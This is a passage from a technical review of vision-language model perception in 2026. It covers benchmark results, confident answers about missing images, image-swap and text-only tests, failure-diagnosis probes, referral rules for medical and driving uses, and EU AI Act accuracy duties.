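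Robot control tests more directly how much the encoder affects actions. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained the same control network with nine different frozen encoders and ran each version on a real two-handed robot, 12 times on each of six tasks. Average success was 43.4% with SigLIP 2, 42.0% with DINOv2 and 76.0% with their own encoder, which had learned to match images with hand movements. The encoder clearly mattered, but the control network was trained from scratch on about 200 demonstrations per task, so it had little chance to learn to use less convenient features. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that freezing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder during robot training cut success on one benchmark from 46.8% to 25.5%, while freezing its word embeddings did not reduce it. They call the visual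 module the main bottleneck, but the comparison is uneven because the rest of the language model can still adapt when its word embeddings are frozen. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) found that a model without a separate encoder outperformed two models with one, but they caution that the models also differed in size and pretraining.

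## How well do the strongest models see in late 2026?

Most of the tests on scans and road scenes used small open models, and the large closed models they included are now at least a year old. The best current systems do much better on many visual tasks, but not all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads text in images as accurately as people do, but it scores less than half as high as a specialist program at finding and classifying cell nuclei.

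### Six leading systems on the same images

Both results come from Rasheed and colleagues, who compared six systems in September 2026 on 55 benchmarks covering 34 visual capabilities. Besides Astra, they tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table gives scores out of 100 for eleven of the capabilities. The reference model is one built for the task or, in some rows, an older general-purpose model.

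| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | – | 98.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | – | 95.8 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 31.1–87.0 | 78.4 | – |
| Medical questions | 86.0 | 73.9–79.7 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | – | 94.0 |
| Driving-scene questions | 80.8 | 71.2–77.1 | 73.1 | 88.1 |
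| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 24.4–46.0 | 59.4 | – |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 20.8–58.2 | 81.8 | – |
| Questions about satellite and aerial images | 46.3 | 39.7–50.0 | 43.9 | – |
| Locating objects in those images | 26.4 | 11.2–20.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

All six systems do badly on microscopy and pathology, where they have to find the nuclei in a tissue sample and name the type of each. The score is macro-F1, which averages over the C types:

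$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

where TP counts the nuclei of a type that the system got right, FP its false alarms and FN its misses. A rare type matters as much as a common one. Suppose a system finds every nucleus on a slide with ten types but gives them all the name of the commonest type, which makes up 60% of them. It scores 0.75 for that type and zero for the other nine, or 7.5% overall. A score of 23.8 is therefore compatible with finding most of the nuclei. Rasheed and colleagues' examples suggest that Astra does locate nuclei well and mostly gets the type wrong, which they attribute to a lack of specialized knowledge. But features that barely distinguished the types would produce the same errors.

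Locating a finding in a 2D medical image is also hard for Astra, which trails the specialist by 20 points. Here a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, so some failures may be near misses.

Astra's lead on medical questions doesn't show that it outperforms a specialist medical model, because the reference was GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model. These questions probably test medical knowledge as much as vision. Astra did beat a specialist model on 3D scans, but that model dates from 2024.

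On driving scenes, Astra answered wrongly 19.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for people. The results include no text-only control, so part of Astra's score may come from the wording of the questions. GPT-4o once did as well on some driving questions with black pictures as with photographs. Astra also judged distance less accurately than a specialist model. Its error in estimating depth was 0.63, about 43% higher than the specialist's 0.44, and its error in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions was 2.3 times as high. A system could correctly report a pedestrian ahead and still misjudge how far away the person is.

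### Drawing the answer

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models draw their results, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers. A model first looks at the image with a tool that can crop, enlarge and adjust contrast. It then writes a program that draws, for example, a map of every gland in a tissue sample. The program runs on a computer without a copy of the image, and an automatic check rejects programs that contain large blocks of pixel data.

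Let X be the image, V the views the model looked at and Ŷ the finished drawing. Because the program never reads the pixels,

$$I(X;\hat Y) \le I(X;V)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The drawing can't contain more information about the image than the model received. The model's internal features lie on the same path, so an accurate drawing shows that they held the necessary detail. An inaccurate one shows only that the detail got lost somewhere. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether perception, memory or program writing was at fault.

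Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. Qwen3.8-Max came next with 37.8. Most of the 54 tasks had only one test image, and each model tried each task once, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On the same tasks, every model scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on coarse features, such as finding roughly the right regions, than on exact outlines.

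All ten models also did worse on real images than on computer-generated ones. Gemini scored 40.8 on the 14 tasks with real images and 73.8 on the 40 with generated images, and Claude scored 25.4 and 72.4. Classical image-processing programs did better on the real images (24.3 against 13.5). The real and generated images came with different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of realism alone. One of the tasks with real images is to trace the blood vessels of the retina. On the first test image, a specialist network scored 97.5 and the best of the ten models scored 18.8. That low score is weak evidence of poor sight, because even someone who saw every vessel perfectly would struggle to describe that many fine branches in code.

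The number of views a model examines may also matter. On a picture of a circuit board with two defects, Gemini examined 70 views and marked both defects, while Claude examined seven and missed the thinner one. This is a single image, but it suggests that some misses come from not examining the image closely enough, which a better encoder wouldn't necessarily fix.

### Tasks that people find easy

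*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people, working independently, all answered correctly. It excludes questions that models had already mastered. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

A question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right, which overstates the accuracy a user would see, since users normally see only one attempt. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt is somewhere between 21.9%, if it got each solved question right only once, and 65.6%, if it got the same questions right every time. When asked how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, but the correct number was 106.

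Removing the questions that models can already answer has the opposite effect and lowers their scores. This probably explains much of the gap between Astra's 98.1 for reading text in Rasheed and colleagues' tests and its 58.0% on the text questions here. Astra reads ordinary text as well as people do, but it still misreads some text that people read easily. In one cartoon, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Astra and three other models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. The error resembles the models' tendency to count two kidneys when a scan shows a fused pair. A similar error on a medicine label, where a model replaced an unfamiliar drug name with a familiar one, would be dangerous.

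The largest gap between models and people comes from *An Exam for Active Observers*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026). Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 questions that require looking back at the image repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the closed loops in it. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. When GPT-5.5 was given only the text, it scored 2.4%, the same as when it had the image but answered without reasoning.

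The models left a larger share of objects uncounted as the number of objects grew. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. When asked which panels differed between two pictures, they missed most of the real differences and seldom reported false ones. A model that inspected scans this way would tend to call them normal. But GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra and the models in MarrBench, so the 10.6% figure does not measure the best models at the end of 2026. It also comes from so few questions that its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 19%.

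### What more reasoning and tools fixed

Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning was enough to bring systems up to the reference level on some tasks, including 2D spatial reasoning and 3D object detection, though it could cost up to 13 times as much as Astra's low setting. If a model fails at first but succeeds after reasoning longer over the same visual tokens, the encoder had already captured the detail in those tokens, and the first failure was an extraction bottleneck. This inference holds only if the model didn't crop or enlarge the image while it reasoned, because that would have given it new tokens.

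More reasoning improved accuracy only slightly on ActiveVision. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, but the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark containing 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Increasing Astra's reasoning effort had an uneven effect on its accuracy. On questions about what had happened before the scene, accuracy was 48%, 64%, 50% and 56% at successively higher effort levels. On questions about whether something is within reach, it stayed between 22% and 26%.

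Letting the models use tools helped more. When Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing code on ActiveVision, Fable 5's score rose to 50.6%, GPT-5.5's to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.4% to 24.7%. Most of the gains came on tasks that can be done by measuring and comparing shapes. Of the 25 questions about following a path, Fable 5 solved ten, GPT-5.5 one and Claude Opus 4.8 three, and none of the models could count the tangled loops. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while a person takes about half a minute.

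The code often failed on realistic textures, and the models didn't catch the errors. In one hedge maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and returned a route straight through it. The model submitted that route despite having an image of it. Users can't assume that a model with tools will check its own work, because checking requires the same visual skill that the tools were meant to replace.

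Guo and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave four models tools for re-examining pictures. The models' combined first-attempt failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases where a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved counting, chart reading and the location of findings in 2D medical images, and raised computing costs by 4% to 20% in the examples they priced. They also report that a specialist model can greatly improve how well a general system locates small objects in satellite images.

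We learn less about the encoder when a model succeeds with tools than when it succeeds by reasoning alone. Cropping sends the encoder a new, enlarged image of the detail, and code reads the pixels without using the encoder. If either fixes an error, the detail was evidently in the image, but the original features may not have captured it.

### How fast are the scores rising?

In January 2026, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced 388 puzzles modelled on material for children under 12, such as mazes, shadow matching and block counting. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and on a 20-question version it was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. By June, according to the score tracker LLM Stats, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had reached 68.5%, closing about two fifths of the gap between Gemini and adults.

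Progress on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* was also quick. OpenAI's Sol models improved from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 to 46.6% with GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's Opus models from 23.5% with version 4.8 to 44.6% with version 5.5. Astra scored highest, at 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing alone can't explain these gains.

It is less clear that a higher score on one benchmark means better sight in general. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 22.2% on BabyVision, so Kimi K2.6 was 46 points ahead of it. On HumanSightBench, Kimi K2.6 led the same model by only ten points, 42.2% to 32.4%. There are several possible reasons:

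- HumanSightBench leaves out questions that models had mastered, which shrinks the lead of stronger models.
- The two models received images at different sizes on HumanSightBench.
- The BabyVision scores may come from different setups. On ActiveVision, permission to run code multiplied Fable 5's score by 14.
- Developers can train models on puzzles of the same kind. Chen and colleagues themselves collected 1,400 extra examples to study the effect of training.

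A model's BabyVision score can rise because the model sees better or because it was trained on similar puzzles, and the score alone doesn't show which. Only better vision would carry over to a hospital's scans.

### Why these scores can't locate the fault

None of these benchmarks shows whether the encoder is what limits the strongest models. Outsiders can't probe or replace the encoders of GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini, because their developers keep the weights private. Qwen3.8-Max is only partly open. Alibaba (2026) announced that the model ranked second in Vision Arena, a public ranking of models on image tasks, and promised to release the weights. But the downloadable version handles only text, as the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out.

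Kimi K3 is the clearest exception among Rasheed and colleagues' six systems. Running the whole model takes a lot of hardware, but its encoder is small enough for many laboratories to probe. If a probe could distinguish nucleus types using the encoder's features, Kimi K3's score of 16.7 on microscopy and pathology would have to be due mostly to later processing or to how the model writes its output. That result might not apply to Astra, which scored higher than Kimi K3 on all eleven capabilities in the table.

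The human scores show that people can do these tasks, so the images usually contain enough information. The comparison with models is not always fair, however, because the people who checked HumanSightBench's questions could enlarge the original images, while some models received resized copies.

Several explanations besides the encoder remain. One is a lack of training on the task, since the pathology specialist was built to classify nuclei and the general systems presumably had far less practice. Another is the form of the answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0 at locating an object described in words but 31.1 at detecting objects, which can mean listing a box for every object in a crowded scene. Its encoder may have missed the smaller objects, or the model may be poor at writing long lists of coordinates. For errors on HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues also list misunderstood questions, bad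 reasoning and mistakes by the program that marks the answers as possible causes.

The share of errors attributed to perception depends on how the error types are defined. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failures and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show and 5% to reasoning. They count missed visual cues, 21% of all failures, as failures of inference. Counting them as failures of perception would raise perception's share to 74%.

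Even then, "perception" would describe what the answer got wrong, not where in the model the error arose. InternVL3.5's failure on the truck's blinkers would have counted as a perception error based on its answers alone, although a probe could decode the correct side from the model's last layer.

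## How can an operator tell that an answer does not rest on the image?

An answer that ignores the image can look exactly like one that uses it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis with no error message.

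The models' written reasoning described imaginary details in the same way as real ones, so reading it did not reveal the problem. Asking a model whether it had enough information is no better. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that models tend to say they did even when an input is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone can't show that an answer did not rest on the image. An operator has to change the image and compare the answers.

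### What a benchmark score can hide

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted visual tokens before they reached the language model. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the test about named objects, by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

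This doesn't mean the models ignored the images. Without any image, seven models scored 50% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Random deletion also leaves tokens from all over the picture. An object that covers ten patches has only about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of losing all ten tokens, and the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

Hiding the object itself was more revealing. Lan and colleagues either covered the object with a black box or used an image generator to replace it with something else. The table shows the percentage of cases in which six models still said the object was there.

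| Model | POPE accuracy | "Yes", object visible | "Yes", box blacked out | "Yes", object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 99 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 96 | 74 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 97 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94 | 96 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 97 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 93 | 44 | 27 |

The models' POPE scores are within four points of each other, but their answers differ widely when the object is no longer visible. Someone choosing by POPE might prefer Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen3-VL-4B, although the larger model still answers "yes" almost twice as often when a black box hides the object. Some of those answers are reasonable guesses from the rest of the scene, but a "yes" is harder to defend when a different object is in plain view. Buyers should therefore ask how much a model's answers change when the relevant evidence is removed, as well as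 what it scores.

Adding an "unknown" option does not reliably stop models from answering without the image. When the image was missing, six of the seven models never chose that option, and the seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of heavily noised images but never when there was no image.

### Replacing the picture with text

Goyal (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*, uses the term "functional blindness" for models that rely on patterns in language to get around poor visual information. Goyal objects to tests that remove the image, because failure without necessary information says little about how well a model uses that information when it has it. The proposed alternative keeps the information and changes its form. Let A be a model's accuracy with the ordinary picture and question, A_text its accuracy when a text description replaces the picture,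 and A_printed its accuracy when the question appears only as text inside the picture. Goyal defines

$$\text{Toll} = A_{\text{text}} - A$$
$$\text{Curse} = A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{printed}}$$
$$\text{Fallacy} = A - A_{\text{printed}}$$

and proposes that in a trustworthy model the largest of the Toll, the Curse and the absolute value of the Fallacy should be zero. If a model predicts prices correctly 95% of the time from a table and 60% from a chart of the same data, its Toll is 35 points. Those figures are hypothetical, and Goyal reports no measurements.

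The Toll could be useful for charts, because the underlying table contains the same facts. It is much less informative for X-rays, because if the text description includes "collapsed lung" and the question is whether the lung has collapsed, the model only has to repeat the answer. The Toll is then close to the ordinary error rate, including errors on images that radiologists also find hard. Goyal treats a positive Fallacy as a sign of a weak encoder and a negative one as a sign of a weak connector, but a model could also do poorly on printed questions because its training included few of them.

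### Finding the step that failed

Wrong answers need different remedies depending on their cause. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated the causes in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used factual questions about pictures, such as which country a landmark is in. They first discarded every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image, which left 6,979 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They then tested each model in four steps:

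1. Recognition: they asked whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, then repeated the question with three wrong names of the same kind. The model had to get all four right, which a coin flip would do one time in 16.
2. Image quality: they blurred, compressed and shrank recognized pictures and added noise, in up to four stages, until the model no longer recognized the subject.
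3. Answer: they asked the original factual question about the pictures that the model recognized.
4. Knowledge: if the answer was wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question.

The results suggest a different response to each kind of failure.

| Cause | Test result | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | Recognition fails only after damage | Request a better image |
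| Unknown subject | Recognition fails on a clear image | Consult a specialist model or a person |
| Fact not recalled | Answer is right once the question includes the name | Identify the subject first, then ask by name |
| Unknown fact | Answer is wrong even with the name | Look up the fact |

Missing knowledge was usually the most common problem. It accounted for 51% to 64% of questions about plants and animals, while failures to recognize the subject accounted for 6% to 26%. A better encoder would not supply the missing facts. These shares probably don't apply to scans or road scenes, because Vo and colleagues chose questions that required outside knowledge.

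In real use, an operator doesn't know the correct name and can't run these tests. Vo and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to predict the outcomes from each model's internal vectors before the model wrote anything. The vector at the last visual token inside the language model best predicted recognition and image quality, while the vectors of the last eight prompt tokens best predicted answers and knowledge.

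The table shows how well the best predictors did. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of positive cases. For the last column, Vo and colleagues trained the predictors without questions about plants and animals, then tested them on those questions.

| Prediction | Score | Random ranking | Score on new data |
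|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognize the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Is the image poor, or the subject unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| Will the answer be right? | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| Is the fact unknown, or only not recalled? | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

A simple detector of blur and noise might match the high score for image quality, because all the poor images had artificial damage and the unknown subjects appeared in clear pictures. The recognition predictor may hardly have generalized to new data, because its score of 74.7 is about what random ranking scored on the original mix of questions. The predictor of correct answers seems to have kept some value, because random ranking would have scored low on the plant and animal questions, which the models rarely answered correctly. Distinguishing facts a model didn't know from facts it failed to recall barely worked anywhere.

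Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a repair. Depending on the predicted cause, GPT-5 cleaned up the image, identified the subject, reworded the question or supplied facts, and the original model answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, supplying facts produced the largest part of the gain. The gain is measured against the models' first answers, so it doesn't show how much came from choosing the right repair and how much from GPT-5's knowledge.

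### A test sequence for a deployment

Before relying on a model, an operator can use local cases with known answers to test whether it uses images, and repeat the tests after each update. A useful first test is to send the same image twice, to measure how often the answers change when the image does not. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one driving model changed 77% of its answers when a blank image replaced the real one. It also changed 79% when the same image was sent again, so the blank image had no measurable effect.

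The next check is the text-only control, in which the operator removes the image and leaves the question unchanged. The prompt should not say that the image is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess, which makes questions seem more dependent on the image than they are. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models passed this control, answering 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it. By contrast, the four leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested on six benchmarks kept 70% to 80% of their scores without images.

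Asadi and colleagues suggest discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, but the filter itself can push scores below chance. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its text-only answers scores zero.

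The next test is to swap the image, as in the audit of chest X-rays. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of replacement in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* and counted how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the new image supported the question. They then trained the model to decline such questions.

| Image shown | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
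| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| From another field | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image from the same field | 37.5 | 24.4 |

A hospital that tested the trained model only with blank images would miss that another patient's scan still often misleads it. The training also raised the share of valid images that the model declined from 2.6% to 14.8%. Where possible, the replacement image should reverse the correct answer, as a mirrored image does for questions about left and right. When De Curtò and colleagues mirrored simulated road scenes, the best of six models correctly reversed only 13% of its left and right decisions. A simple image-processing program reversed all of its decisions, so the images contained the necessary information.

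The operator should then cover the relevant region and compare the result with covering an area of equal size elsewhere, as the X-ray audit did. Some answers may stay the same while the model becomes less certain, as Lan and colleagues found. Where the model's probabilities are available, a measure such as the Visual Sensitivity Index can detect this change in certainty.

Results for each finding matter more than the average, and rare findings need more cases than a small test set usually contains. If a model misses none of n positive cases, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

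$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

With ten cases, p is 26%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 cases. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) recommends reporting both the results for the worst category and the share of cases the system refers to a person. It leaves the hospital to decide how serious each kind of error is and how many cases its staff can review.

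Models will still receive wrong images after deployment, and a separate program can catch many of them. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a CLIP encoder to check whether the image matched the question, and withheld the answer if it didn't. Fourteen models had answered without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time, and the check reduced this to 7.5%. The check can't detect when a model receives the right image but ignores it.

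### Deciding which cases go to a person

A referral rule determines which answers the system may give alone. Its coverage is the share of cases the system answers alone, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In an example from De Curtò and colleagues, two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether the vehicle ahead was dangerously close in simulated traffic. Each model saw every scene twice, once as it was and once mirrored, which gave four votes per scene. Two or more votes for danger raised an alarm. The table gives the results for 272 images, with counts calculated from the published rates.

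| Rule | Referred | Kept | Missed dangers | False alarms | Error rate among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 272 | 9 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Refer two-to-two ties | 48 | 224 | 9 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Refer any disagreement | 96 | 176 | 1 | 0 | 0.6% |

Referring ties removed the three false alarms but caught none of the nine missed dangers. Eight of those nine came from images with exactly one vote for danger, which the system treated as safe. Referring every disagreement caught those eight, but it meant referring 35% of the images.

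The reviewer will also make mistakes. For N cases with coverage φ, selective risk R and a reviewer error rate h, the expected number of errors is

$$N\left[\phi R + (1-\phi)h\right].$$

A reviewer who is wrong on 5% of the 96 referred images would add about 4.8 errors to the one that remains, for a total of 5.8 instead of 12. The system made 11 errors on those 96 images, so referral helps only if the reviewer is wrong on fewer than 11 of them, or about 11%. No person could review images quickly enough in a moving car, so de Curtò and colleagues suggest handing them to a conventional controller. One error in 176 images is also compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and the images came from only 12 simulated drives.

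A simpler rule, referring every answer with low stated confidence, worked poorly on brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether 1,206 MRI slices from brain-tumour patients showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. No confidence threshold brought the error rate of any model's remaining answers down to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit, Gemma 4 12B could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and the other models for at most 2.5%. The researchers scored answers against outlines drawn from several types of scan, so some "errors" may concern changes that were not visible on the slice shown.

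Gemma's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. It averaged 96.9% when the model correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it did so wrongly. The reliability of such answers depends heavily on the patients. If a share π of slices is abnormal, the share of positive answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

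Gemma detected 61.6% of abnormal slices (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 70.2% of normal ones (its specificity). In this test, where 70% of slices were abnormal, 17% of its positive answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal, 81% would be wrong. A hospital therefore needs to test a referral rule on the kind of patients it will serve, and choose the threshold on a separate set of patients.

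### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Providers must state the accuracy levels and how they measured them, and must design systems to cope with errors, faults and inputs made to mislead them. The Act sets no minimum score. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* notes that the later date covers medical devices. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle-approval rules.
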